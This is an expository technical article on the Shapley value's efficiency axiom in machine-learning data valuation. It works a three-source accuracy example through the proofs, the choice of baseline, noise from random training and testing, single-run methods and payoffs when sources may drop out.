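# The Shapley value's efficiency axiom when a coalition's payoff is an expected model performance

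## The Shapley value and the axiom that the shares add up

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. It gives each member the average amount by which the group's earnings change when that member joins. Economists use it to share out profits and costs, and political scientists use it to measure how much power each party holds in a parliament. Shapley derived the rule from a short list of conditions, or axioms. One of them, the efficiency axiom, requires the members' shares to add up to exactly what the whole group earned.

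Since 2019, machine learning researchers have applied the rule to training data, which they call data valuation. The members of the group are pieces of data, such as single examples or one hospital's records, and the earnings are the performance of a model trained on them, usually its accuracy on test examples. The axiom is harder to interpret here. Because training involves chance, the quantity to divide is an expected performance, an average over many possible runs, and nobody receives it in cash. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that the axiom is not essential in machine learning and may not even be sensible there. But some uses of data valuation do involve cash. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, describe a market they were building with a large US hospital, in which patients submit medical records and analysts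 pay to train models on them, so the payment has to be split among the patients.

The "efficiency" in the axiom's name does not refer to computational speed. Jia and colleagues use "efficient" in their title to mean fast to compute, and they call the axiom "group rationality".

### Coalitions, marginal contributions and the formula

A coalitional game consists of a set N of n players and a payoff v(S) for every subset, or coalition, S of N. The full set N is the grand coalition. In the classical theory, the payoff is money or something that behaves like it. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes a currency that players can transfer to one another at a one-to-one rate. In data valuation, v(S) is usually the expected performance of a model trained on S.

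Take an invented case with three data sources, A, B and C, and a classifier that must choose between two equally common answers. Without any data it can only guess, and it is right half the time. The expected accuracies are:

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

A and B are good sources that partly overlap. Each alone raises accuracy 0.20 above guessing, but together they raise it by 0.30 rather than 0.40. C is a bad source, perhaps full of wrong labels. Alone it leaves accuracy at the level of guessing, and it lowers the accuracy of every coalition of good sources that it joins.

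The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S with i) minus v(S), the change in payoff when i joins. This change depends on which players are already in S. A adds 0.20 to the empty coalition, 0.10 to B, 0.14 to C, and 0.13 to B and C together. The Shapley value of A is a weighted average of these four numbers.

One way to get the weights is to imagine that the players arrive in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely, and that each player receives its marginal contribution to those who came before. If P is the set of players who precede i in a given order, then

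φ_i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(P with i) − v(P)].

For three players there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| B, A, C | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| B, C, A | 0.13 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| C, A, B | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| C, B, A | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
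| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 |

So A and B are worth 0.15 each, and C is worth −0.03. The values sum to 0.27, the accuracy with all three sources (0.77) minus the accuracy of guessing (0.50).

The same rule has a subset form, which skips the orders and goes through the coalitions directly:

φ_i = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

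The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. For A, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining B, 1/6 for joining C and 1/3 for joining both. A's Shapley value is therefore 0.20/3 + 0.10/6 + 0.14/6 + 0.13/3 = 0.15, as before.

Grouping the coalitions by size simplifies the formula further. Let Δ_j(i) be player i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of j − 1 others. For A, Δ_1 is 0.20, Δ_2 is the average of 0.10 and 0.14, and Δ_3 is 0.13. The Shapley value is the plain average of Δ_1 to Δ_n, which Kwon and Zou use as their definition. Each size gets the same weight, 1/n, so individual coalitions can get very different weights. With 100 players, the one coalition of the other 99 gets as much weight as all 4,851 coalitions of two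 others combined.

Those weights matter because marginal contributions change with coalition size. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), which treats whole datasets as players, derives a leading term for the marginal contribution that falls as 1/k, where k is the number of datasets already in the coalition. By that estimate, a dataset changes the payoff ten times as much when it joins ten others as when it joins a hundred.

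### The four axioms

Shapley did not start from the averages. He asked which rules meet certain conditions, and found only one. The usual modern list has four:

1. Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same value.
2. Null player: a player whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero gets zero.
3. Linearity: if the payoff is a weighted sum of two other payoffs, each player's value is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two games.
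4. Efficiency: the players' values sum to v(N) − v(empty set).

In the example, symmetry gives A and B equal values. Of the four axioms, linearity has the least to do with ethics, and Serrano regards its simpler form, additivity, as a mathematical convenience with little normative content. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives it more substance by interpreting it in terms of probability. If one of two equally probable games will be chosen at random, a player's value before the choice is the average of that player's values in the two games.

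The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives Shapley's own list, which has three axioms because his efficiency axiom also covers null players. It says that if a coalition T carries the game, meaning that players outside T never affect a payoff, then the values of the players in T sum to v(T). When T includes every player, this is ordinary efficiency. If player i is null, the coalition of everyone except i also carries the game, so the values sum to the same total with or without i, and i must get zero.

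"Efficiency" is a slightly misleading name, as Serrano points out. Economists call an outcome efficient when no larger total is available. Dividing v(N) in full guarantees this only in superadditive games, where merging two separate coalitions never lowers their total payoff. The example is not superadditive, because A and B reach 0.80 without C, while the grand coalition reaches 0.77. The axiom still requires the shares to add up to the grand coalition's gain of 0.27, although A and B alone would gain 0.30. Test accuracy can hardly be superadditive, since it cannot exceed 1 and two good sources nearly always overlap.

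In the proof that the Shapley value is unique, efficiency sets the size of the shares. If we measure payoffs from the baseline, the empty coalition gets zero. For any nonempty coalition T, there is a simple game that pays 1 to every coalition containing all of T and 0 to the rest. Players outside T are null and get zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal values. By efficiency those values sum to 1, so each is 1/|T|. Every game can be written as a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so linearity extends the result to all games.

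In the example the weights are 0.20 on A, 0.20 on B, 0 on C, −0.10 on AB, −0.06 on AC, −0.06 on BC and 0.09 on ABC. A gets all of the weight on A, half of the weight on each pair it belongs to and a third of the weight on ABC, for a total of 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.15. Without efficiency, the members of a coalition T would still get equal values, but the other axioms would not fix the size of those values, which is why there are many rules that drop the axiom.

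Efficiency is also an axiom in H. Peyton Young's 1985 characterization of the Shapley value, which replaces linearity and the null player axiom with the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's marginal contributions. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies this requirement, symmetry and efficiency.

Hart describes another route, which starts from the leave-one-out value, v(N) minus v(N without i), the most obvious way to credit a player. These values do not in general add up to v(N). In the example they are 0.13, 0.13 and −0.03, which sum to 0.23, not 0.27. Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell therefore assigned each coalition another number, its potential, chosen so that the leave-one-out differences in potential sum to the payoff in the game and in all its subgames. The potential is unique up to an added constant, and its differences are the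 Shapley values. With payoffs counted from 0.50, the potential of ABC is 0.32, that of AB is 0.35, and that of AC and BC is 0.17. A's value is 0.32 − 0.17 = 0.15, and C's is 0.32 − 0.35 = −0.03.

### Two proofs of efficiency

The table of arrival orders already contains a proof. Every row sums to 0.27, whatever the order. In the order A, B, C the three contributions are

[v(A) − v(none)] + [v(AB) − v(A)] + [v(ABC) − v(AB)].

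Each intermediate payoff is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to v(ABC) − v(none). The same happens with n players in any order. Because the contributions sum to v(N) − v(empty set) in every order, the players' average contributions also sum to that amount.

This argument works for any distribution over orders. If A always came first, B second and C third, the values would be 0.20, 0.10 and −0.03 and would still add up. Symmetry would fail, though, because A and B are identical but A would get twice as much as B.

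A proof by coalition size is longer but shows more about what the players are dividing. Let V_k be the average payoff over all coalitions of size k, which Dragan, Driessen and Funaki (1996) call the average worth in *Collinearity between the Shapley value and the egalitarian division rules*. When the payoff is model performance, V_0, V_1, ..., V_n is an average learning curve, where V_k is the expected performance from k pieces of data picked at random from the n.

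Now add up Δ_j(i) over all players i. Each Δ_j(i) is an average over C(n−1, j−1) coalitions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the sum over players:

- The payoff of each coalition of size j appears with a plus sign j times, once for each member that could have joined last. There are C(n, j) such coalitions, and j × C(n, j) = n × C(n−1, j−1), so these terms come to n × V_j.
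- The payoff of each coalition of size j − 1 appears with a minus sign n − j + 1 times, once for each outsider that could join. Here (n − j + 1) × C(n, j−1) = n × C(n−1, j−1), so these terms come to n × V_(j−1).

Therefore, the players' average marginal contributions at size j sum to n(V_j − V_(j−1)), which is n times one step of the learning curve. The Shapley value puts weight 1/n on each size, so the n cancels and the steps add up to V_n − V_0, which is v(N) − v(empty set).

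In the example V_0 is 0.50, V_1 is about 0.633, V_2 is about 0.693 and V_3 is 0.77.

| | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ_j(A) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Δ_j(B) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Δ_j(C) | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Sum, equal to 3(V_j − V_(j−1)) | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The shares divide the rise of the average learning curve from no data to all the data. Every step counts once because all sizes have equal weight. If all the weight were on the last size, the total would be three times the last step, 0.23, which is the leave-one-out sum.

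Dragan and colleagues also write each player's value in terms of the curve. With payoffs measured from the baseline, every player starts with an equal share of the total, here 0.09. For each size h below n, the formula subtracts the average payoff of the size-h coalitions without the player from V_h, divides the difference by h, and adds the result to the player's share. For C, these corrections are about −0.067 at size one and −0.053 at size two, which lower its share from 0.09 to −0.03. The corrections at each size sum to zero over all players, so the values still add up to the total.

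### How training data became players

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) introduced Data Shapley in *What is your data worth?*, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits them and Jia and colleagues with bringing the Shapley value to data valuation. Their game is defined by a fixed training set, a learning algorithm, and a score for the trained model. The players are single training examples or whole sources of them, and a coalition's payoff is the score of the model that the algorithm trains on it. The value of a piece of data therefore depends on the other data, the algorithm, and the score. In one experiment, the players were 22 British health centres whose patients' records trained a model to predict colon cancer. Nottingham's value was clearly negative, like C's. Ghorbani and Zou hypothesised that its patients were atypical. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease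 in the population as a whole, but at Nottingham healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age.

Ghorbani and Zou motivate the method with compensation for patients, but their conditions do not include efficiency. They require only the null player condition, symmetry and additivity, and state that any rule meeting all three must be the Shapley value up to an arbitrary constant C. In the three-source example, C = 1/3 gives the values above, and C = 1 gives 0.45, 0.45 and −0.09, which sum to 0.81. Their claim is too strong, because the three conditions single out the Shapley value only when efficiency is added. Leave-one-out values also meet the three conditions, as Kwon and Zou's later theorem on such rules implies, but they are not a multiple of the Shapley values. Source C's leave-one-out value is −0.03, the same as its Shapley value, while source A's is 0.13 rather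 than 0.15.

The estimation procedure still preserves the total. It draws random orders, adds the data one piece at a time, retrains, and records each change in score. The changes telescope, so the estimates from even a single order sum to the full rise in the score, provided that the same data always produce the same score. Randomness in training can break this condition. To save time, the procedure stops retraining once the score is within a set tolerance of the full model's and assigns zero to the remaining data in that order. The sum can then differ from the total, but by less than the tolerance.

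### The baseline

In classical games the empty coalition earns nothing. Hart assumes v(empty set) = 0, and Dragan and colleagues call it a standard requirement. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues include it in the definition of a game in their 2022 survey, *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*. With this assumption, efficiency means that the players' values sum to v(N), the payoff of the full coalition. In the survey's worked example, three players earn 25 together, and their values, 32/6, 50/6 and 68/6, sum to 25.

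In the example, a classifier with no training data scores 0.50, so the sources share a gain of 0.27, not the full 0.77. Papers on data valuation handle this baseline in different ways. Ghorbani and Zou's procedure starts every order from the score on the empty set, so its estimates sum to the full-data score minus the empty-set score. Jia and colleagues set the empty payoff to zero "without loss of generality". This leaves every marginal contribution unchanged if the same constant is subtracted from every other payoff, but the total is then a gain in accuracy rather than an accuracy. Kwon and Zou give the empty set the performance of the best constant predictor, which returns the same answer for every input, but write efficiency as values summing to the performance on the full data. Their formula sums to the difference between the two performances, so the axiom as they write it holds only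 where the constant predictor scores zero.

SHAP explains a model's predictions by applying the Shapley value to its input features. In Rozemberczki and colleagues' formulation, the baseline v(empty set) is a separate term that belongs to no player, and this term plus the players' values equals v(N).

Setting the baseline to zero without changing the other payoffs distorts the shares. The first source to arrive then gets credit for the 0.50 accuracy that guessing achieves. Each source arrives first equally often, so each value rises by 0.50/3, or about 0.167. A and B rise to about 0.317 each and C to about 0.137. The values now sum to 0.77 and the ranking is unchanged, but C has a positive share even though it makes the model worse. A source that never changed the accuracy would also get about 0.167.

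The total to divide also depends on the baseline. If 90% of test patients are healthy, a predictor that always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time. With that predictor as the baseline, the shares for a model with 92% accuracy add up to 0.02. If the baseline is instead a coin toss, which is right half the time, they add up to 0.42, and each of the n players receives 0.40/n more.

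## What the shares add up to when training and testing are random

The three-source example assigns one accuracy to each coalition, but two training runs on the same data usually produce models with different scores, because most neural networks start from random weights and see the training examples in a random order. We can make the payoff depend only on the data by defining v(S) as the mean score over all the runs the algorithm could make on S. Wang and Jia (2022) call this a natural choice in *Data Banzhaf*. The 0.77 in the example is such a mean.

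### The theorem for mean scores

Efficiency survives the change. Let v_r(S) be the score on S in run r, where r stands for everything random about the training. For a fixed r, v_r is an ordinary game with one number per coalition, and its Shapley values add up to v_r(N) − v_r(empty set). The mean game v is a weighted sum of these games, with the probabilities of the runs as weights. By linearity, each player's value in v is therefore the mean of that player's values in the games v_r, and adding over the players gives

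φ_1 + ... + φ_n = E[v_r(N)] − E[v_r(empty set)].

The shares add up to the mean score of the full-data model minus the mean baseline score. This holds whether or not the runs on different coalitions share a random seed, because v(S) depends only on the runs on S.

Suppose that, in the example, only training on all three sources is random, and it gives a performance of 0.74 or 0.80 with equal probability. The grand coalition's payoff has weight 1/3 in each source's Shapley value, so a drop of 0.03 in that payoff lowers each value by 0.01.

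| Score of the full-data model | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.77 (the mean) | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 |

The argument also covers random test data. Accuracy on a test set is an average over its examples, so a source's value for the whole set is the average of its values for the individual examples. If the examples are drawn at random from a population, the shares add up, on average over draws, to the gain in accuracy on that population.

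### One model, one score

A hospital that trains on the three sources will use one model. If that model scores 0.74, it gains 0.24 over guessing, while the shares add up to 0.27. The difference of 0.03 is as large as C's whole value. It would remain even if we knew every share exactly, because the shares add up to the average gain over random training and testing, and the hospital's result is a single draw.

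A random test set can produce a gap of the same size. If a model's true accuracy is 0.77, its measured accuracy on 200 randomly chosen examples has a standard error of about 0.03.

The game theory survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) describes contracts that fix each player's payment for every possible state of the world. A contract is efficient at a state if the payments there add up to what the grand coalition earns in that state, and it is efficient if this holds at every state. In the example, a contract that pays A, B and C fixed amounts of 0.15, 0.15 and −0.03 pays out 0.27 in both states. This total is right on average, but the contract is efficient at neither state, because the grand coalition earns 0.24 in one and 0.30 in the other.

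### Whether the estimates add up

Nobody can train on every coalition of a large dataset, so researchers estimate the shares. Whether the estimates sum to the correct total depends on how researchers reuse the coalitions' scores.

In Ghorbani and Zou's random-order procedure, each score ends one step and starts the next, so the recorded changes telescope even when the scores are noisy. In every order they sum to that order's score for N minus the baseline. The averages over m orders therefore sum to the average of the m scores for N minus the average baseline. If the score for N has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the baseline is fixed, this sum typically differs from the mean gain by about 0.003 after 100 orders. If a program trains on N only once and reuses the score, drawing more orders does not reduce the error. For example, if that run scored 0.74 and the baseline is 0.50, the estimates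 always sum to 0.24. If a program trains two fresh models for each marginal contribution, the changes no longer telescope.

Another design draws a separate collection of coalitions for each player. Wang and Jia describe it as the simple Monte Carlo method for the Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally, and it also works for the Shapley value if the draws follow the Shapley weights. Each estimate is right on average, but the sum varies with the draws, even when training involves no chance. Suppose we draw one coalition per player and record how much the player changes its score. If A joins B (0.10), B joins A and C (0.13), and C joins nobody (0.00), the estimates sum to 0.23. If A and B each join nobody (0.20 each) and C joins A (−0.06), they sum to 0.34. Spreading the gap equally over the players would restore the correct total, but it would also give a share of the gap to a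 player that never changed a score.

Ghorbani and Zou's early stopping also changes the sum, because it gives zero to the players left in an order once the score is within a tolerance of the full model's score. With a tolerance of 0.05, two of the six orders in the example stop early, those that start with A and B, since 0.80 is within 0.05 of 0.77. C then gets zero instead of −0.03 in those orders, which raises its average from −0.03 to −0.02 and the sum from 0.27 to 0.28. The tolerance limits this error only relative to the score the procedure uses for the full model. If that score comes from a single run, it adds an error of its own.

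### Noise in the individual shares

Estimated Shapley values can have the right sum even when the individual values are badly wrong. If the score for a coalition S other than the empty set or the grand coalition N is too high, the Shapley formula raises the values of S's members and lowers everyone else's by the same total. For example, if the run on A and B scores 0.83 instead of 0.80, A and B each gain 0.005 and C loses 0.01. Only errors in the scores of N and the empty set affect the sum, so checking it cannot detect errors in the other scores.

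Those errors can be large. Suppose we train once on each of the seven nonempty coalitions, and every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. C's true value is −0.03, and its estimated value has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors follow a normal distribution, C gets a positive share about one time in fifteen. A and B are identical, but the difference between their estimated values has a standard deviation of 0.03.

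Wang and Jia estimated the leave-one-out and Shapley values of 20 randomly chosen images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, after giving 5 of them wrong labels. The payoff was a neural network's accuracy on held-out data. They repeated the estimation 5 times, changing only the random seed of the training, and compared the image rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values. For both, the variation between runs was much larger than the values themselves, and the estimates for the mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those for the clean ones.

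Wang and Jia also found that, for every k up to 50, fewer than 10% of the images in the top or bottom k% stayed there in all the runs under either rule. The Banzhaf value reached a rank correlation of 0.856, which they explain with a theorem about its robustness to noise. A ranking does not depend on the total, so the experiment is not evidence for or against the efficiency axiom itself. It does show that making the Shapley shares add up to the total did not protect the individual shares from noise.

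The simplest remedy is to keep the Shapley value and average more runs. Sixteen runs per coalition would cut the standard deviation of C's value from 0.02 to 0.005, but would require 112 trainings for three sources. With 20 sources there are more than a million coalitions, so only a sample of them can be run. Wang and Jia reject the approach because it takes too much computation, and note that an estimate from only one or a few runs is very noisy.

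### Noise in the test data

Random errors in training scatter the shares in both directions, but noise in the test data can push them in one direction. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of the validation examples, the held-out data used to score the models, and left the training data unchanged. They used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a point by its closest training examples and have a fast exact formula for the Shapley value. As the noise grew, the average value fell, the spread of the values shrank, and fewer training points had positive values. They found the shift on synthetic data and on a real dataset of credit card clients.

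The average value falls because efficiency makes it equal to the gain in score divided by the number of training points. The same data produced a smaller gain on the harder, noisy test, and that smaller gain is the right total to divide if the noisy test is the one that matters.

Shen and colleagues trace the smaller spread and the loss of positive values to changes in which training points are nearest to each validation point. Neither effect follows from the axiom. Validation points near a class boundary have neighbours with mixed labels, so positive and negative contributions cancel and the values bunch together near zero. Validation points far from a boundary account for most of the lost positive values. In a test with two such points, about 700 more training points lost a positive value than gained one, compared with roughly 500 and 300 for pairs that included a boundary point.

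One proposed correction stretches the values to match their spread under clean validation data, then adds a constant to every value so that the fraction of positive values also matches. On the synthetic data and six real datasets, the corrected distribution was much closer to the clean one. The stretching leaves the sum unchanged because it works around the mean of each group of validation points, but adding the constant changes the sum by n times the constant. The procedure doesn't make the new sum equal the gain on either the noisy or the clean data, so the corrected values are no longer shares of a particular total. The correction also needs the clean validation results as a reference, and anyone who has those could compute the clean shares directly.

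### Dividing the result of a single run

We can also divide the performance of a single training run rather than an average over runs. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, argue that people mostly want to know what the data contributed to the model they trained and deployed. Retraining on subsets measures the data's average contribution to the learning algorithm, which can be quite different.

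Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, uses the fact that training proceeds in small steps. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure, each step takes a random batch of examples and moves the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the error on them. Wang and colleagues treat every step as a separate game:

1. The players are the examples in the batch. Examples outside the batch cannot affect the step and get zero for it.
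2. The payoff of a subset S of the batch is the fall in validation loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, if the step used only the examples in S. The step starts from the parameters the real run had reached.
3. An example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values in all the steps, which linearity allows.

The empty subset leaves the parameters unchanged, so its payoff is zero. By efficiency, the shares in each step add up to the actual fall in loss in that step. When these falls are summed over the run, the intermediate losses cancel, so the shares add up to the loss of the untrained network minus the loss of the final model. This total is for the run that happened, but it differs from the 0.24 in the example because it is measured in loss rather than accuracy and its baseline is a randomly initialised network.

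The payoff of a smaller coalition is also not the score of a model trained on that coalition's data alone, because every training step begins from parameters that all the data helped to produce. Leaving out one hospital at step 500 removes its effect on that step but not on the 499 steps before. Two methods that each satisfy efficiency can therefore give the same hospital quite different shares.

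To avoid computing the loss for every subset, Wang and colleagues approximate each step with a Taylor expansion, so the shares can add up to slightly more or less than the actual gain. For example, a model might have a single parameter w = 1, a validation loss of w²/2, a learning rate of 0.1, and two training examples with gradients 0.6 and 0.4. The step moves w to 0.9, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405, a gain of 0.095. The first-order formula multiplies the learning rate, the validation gradient (1) and each example's gradient, which gives shares of 0.06 and 0.04 that sum to 0.10. The second-order formula subtracts a term for the curvature of the loss, which gives 0.057 and 0.038 and the correct sum of 0.095. On GPT-2, a small language model, Wang and colleagues found errors generally below 10% for the first-order approximation and below 4% for the second-order one.

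The values have been useful for cleaning data. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and found negative second-order values for about 16% of the texts. When they removed those texts and retrained, the model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps.

The method requires validation data before training starts, and it works only when training proceeds in steps. The shares hold for only one run, since a second run with another seed has a different total and different shares. Wang and colleagues accept that retraining is still the better way to judge what data contribute to the learning process in general.

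The shares also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Most deep learning models use Adam, which rescales each step using stored averages of past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to Adam and reports that values based on plain gradient descent had a correlation of about 0.11 with true contributions under Adam. Shapley values estimated by retraining under each of the two optimisers had a correlation of 0.058. Part of that disagreement may be noise, because Wang and Jia found almost no agreement between repeated runs of the same optimiser.

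Adam carries earlier gradients forward, so it moves the parameters even if the current batch is empty. In a game that starts from the empty batch, the change in loss from this movement is part of the baseline, and the shares of the examples in the batch add up only to the rest of the change.

### Payoffs as random variables

One can also keep the whole distribution of scores. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, define games in which every payoff and every player's value is a random variable. They aim to explain a model's predictions, with input features as the players, but the definitions also apply to training data.

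They write the payoff as v(S, ε), where ε is the random noise, and require all coalitions to share the same ε. A marginal contribution is then v(S with i, ε) − v(S, ε), which varies with ε. They prove that a player's Shapley value, averaged over ε, equals its ordinary Shapley value in the game whose payoffs are the means. They also prove a stronger form of efficiency. Averaging each player's marginal contributions over coalitions, with ε left random, gives shares that sum to v(N, ε) − v(empty set, ε) for every ε. In the table with 0.74 and 0.80, for example, A's share is 0.14 or 0.16, and in both cases the shares add up to the realised gain.

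The shared noise is needed to treat null players properly. Suppose a model answers a test question correctly with probability 0.77, and a useless source leaves that probability unchanged. If the models with and without the source draw their answers independently, one is right and the other wrong about 35% of the time, and the source seems to change the outcome each time. With shared noise, its contribution is always zero. Franceschi and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed where no formula is available. This works well for prediction but less well for training, where the same seed can produce quite different batches once the dataset changes.

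### Shares promised before the outcome

This leaves open what to pay people who need a contract before the model exists. Economists and operations researchers took up the problem in the 1970s, long before data valuation. Charnes and Granot proposed a two-stage process, which they developed in *Coalitional and Chance-Constrained Solutions to n-Person Games, II*. As Grabisch and Lorenzini describe it, the players first receive promises that add up to a chosen quantile of the grand coalition's random payoff, such as its median, so that there is a good chance of keeping them. The second stage corrects the promises once the payoff is known. Granot's simplest correction scales all the payments by the same factor so that they add up to the realised total.

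About twenty years later, Suijs, Borm and colleagues split the payment into two parts. Player i receives d_i + r_i × (X − E[X]), where X is the realised payoff. The amounts d_i add up to the expected payoff. The fractions r_i are non-negative and add up to 1, and they say how much of any surplus or shortfall each player bears. The payments then add up to X whatever happens. Suppose the full-data model scores 0.74, and the sources had promises equal to their Shapley values:

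| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised shares | 0.150 | 0.150 | −0.030 | 0.27 |
| Scaled to the realised gain | 0.133 | 0.133 | −0.027 | 0.24 |
| Shortfall split equally | 0.140 | 0.140 | −0.040 | 0.24 |
| A bears the whole shortfall | 0.120 | 0.150 | −0.030 | 0.24 |

All three corrections divide the realised gain in full, so the efficiency axiom gives no reason to prefer one. Scaling shrinks C's penalty when the model turns out worse. If the model scored 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, scaling would give C a positive share and A and B negative ones. Charnes and Granot's model avoids this by assuming that payoffs and promises are never negative, but a harmful data source violates that assumption. Splitting the shortfall avoids these problems and needs only one new number after training, the final model's score.

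Players can also agree in advance that each will get a fixed fraction of whatever the grand coalition earns, with the fractions adding up to 1. *On Three Shapley-Like Solutions for Cooperative Games with Random Payoffs* (Timmer, Borm and Tijs, 2000) gives the example of two firms that agree on their profit shares before a research project starts. If every player cares only about expected payoffs, the fractions are the Shapley values of the mean game divided by the expected total, and the payments match the scaled row of the table.

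Formulas for the Shapley value that agree when payoffs are certain can disagree when payoffs are random and players judge risk differently. Timmer and colleagues start from three such formulas. One averages marginal contributions over arrival orders, and the other two divide up the extra amount that each coalition earns beyond its smaller coalitions. They can disagree because a player's share of one coalition's random payoff has to be converted into a share of another's, at a rate that depends on the player's attitude to risk. In one example, three players earn a total that is uniformly distributed between 3 and 7. Players 1 and 3 judge a random payoff by its median, and player 2, who is more cautious, judges it by its lower quartile. Averaging over orders gives the players 40.0%, 21.7% and 38.3% of the total, while dividing the coalitions' extra amounts gives 38.3%, 23.3% and 38.3%. Both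 sets of shares add up to 100%, so the players receive the whole realised total either way.

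## When the payoff averages over random subsets or random datasets

In all the cases so far, the final model is trained on every source's data, and only its score is uncertain. In practice, a source may drop out, a server may call on only a few data owners at a time, or a seller may not know what data a buyer already has. The payoff is then an average over datasets as well as training runs, and the grand coalition's model may never be trained.

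### Sources that may drop out

Suppose that A, B and C each deliver their data independently with probability p. When coalition S signs up, let w(S) be the expected value of v on the random subset of S that delivers. Since w assigns one number to every coalition, it is an ordinary game, and its Shapley values sum to w(N) − w(empty set).

To express this total in terms of v, let f(t) be the expected payoff when every player takes part with probability t. Game theorists know f as the diagonal of the multilinear extension, a tool that Guillermo Owen introduced. When everyone signs up, the expected payoff is f(p). When nobody does, it is the baseline, f(0). The shares therefore satisfy

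φ_1 + ... + φ_n = f(p) − f(0).

This generally equals v(N) − v(empty set) only if p = 1. The number f(p) is also an average of the learning curve V_k, weighted by the probability that exactly k players deliver.

The individual shares follow from a short derivation:

1. Let each player arrive at a random time between 0 and 1 instead of drawing a random order. All orders are still equally likely, so the average marginal contribution is still the Shapley value.
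2. If player i arrives at time s, each other player has arrived with probability s and delivers with probability p. It is therefore present with probability sp.
3. Let D_i(t) be player i's expected marginal contribution to a random set that contains each other player with probability t. Player i delivers with probability p, so at time s it adds p × D_i(sp) on average.
4. Averaging over s, with t = sp, gives φ_i = the integral of D_i(t) from t = 0 to t = p.

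The sum of D_i(t) over all players is the slope of f at t, so the integrals add up to f(p) − f(0).

In the three-source example, A joins nobody with probability (1 − t)², only B or only C with probability t(1 − t) each, and both with probability t². So D_A(t) = 0.20(1 − t)² + 0.24t(1 − t) + 0.13t², and D_C(t) = −0.12t(1 − t) − 0.03t². With p = 0.5, integrating from 0 to p gives 0.08375 each for A and B and −0.01125 for C. These sum to 0.15625, compared with 0.27 when all three sources deliver.

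We can reach the same shares by dividing the gain after we know who delivered. Absent sources are null players in that game, and linearity makes each share in w the average of the shares after the draw. With p = 0.5, the eight possible outcomes are equally likely:

| Who delivers | Gain | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
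| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.03 |
| B, C | 0.14 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| A, B, C | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Average | 0.15625 | 0.08375 | 0.08375 | −0.01125 |

A contract that always paid the full-participation shares would pay out 0.27 for an average gain of 0.156. Scaling all the shares down by the same factor to total 0.156 would also be wrong. A keeps 56% of its full-participation share, but C keeps only 38% of its penalty because it does harm only when combined with a good source.

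*Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (Bachrach, Meir and colleagues, 2012) studies this kind of game, which it calls the reliability extension, for base payoffs of 0 or 1. Each player can have its own survival probability. A player's Shapley value is then its survival probability times its expected marginal contribution to the surviving players who arrived before it. When all the survival probabilities are equal, this formula is the integral above.

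In one of their examples, a message can travel over a direct link or along a path of three links, and each link works independently with probability 1/2. The message gets through with probability 9/16. The integral gives the direct link a share of about 0.484 and each of the other links about 0.026, and these shares add up to 9/16. If no link failed, the shares would be 3/4 and 1/12, and they would add up to 1.

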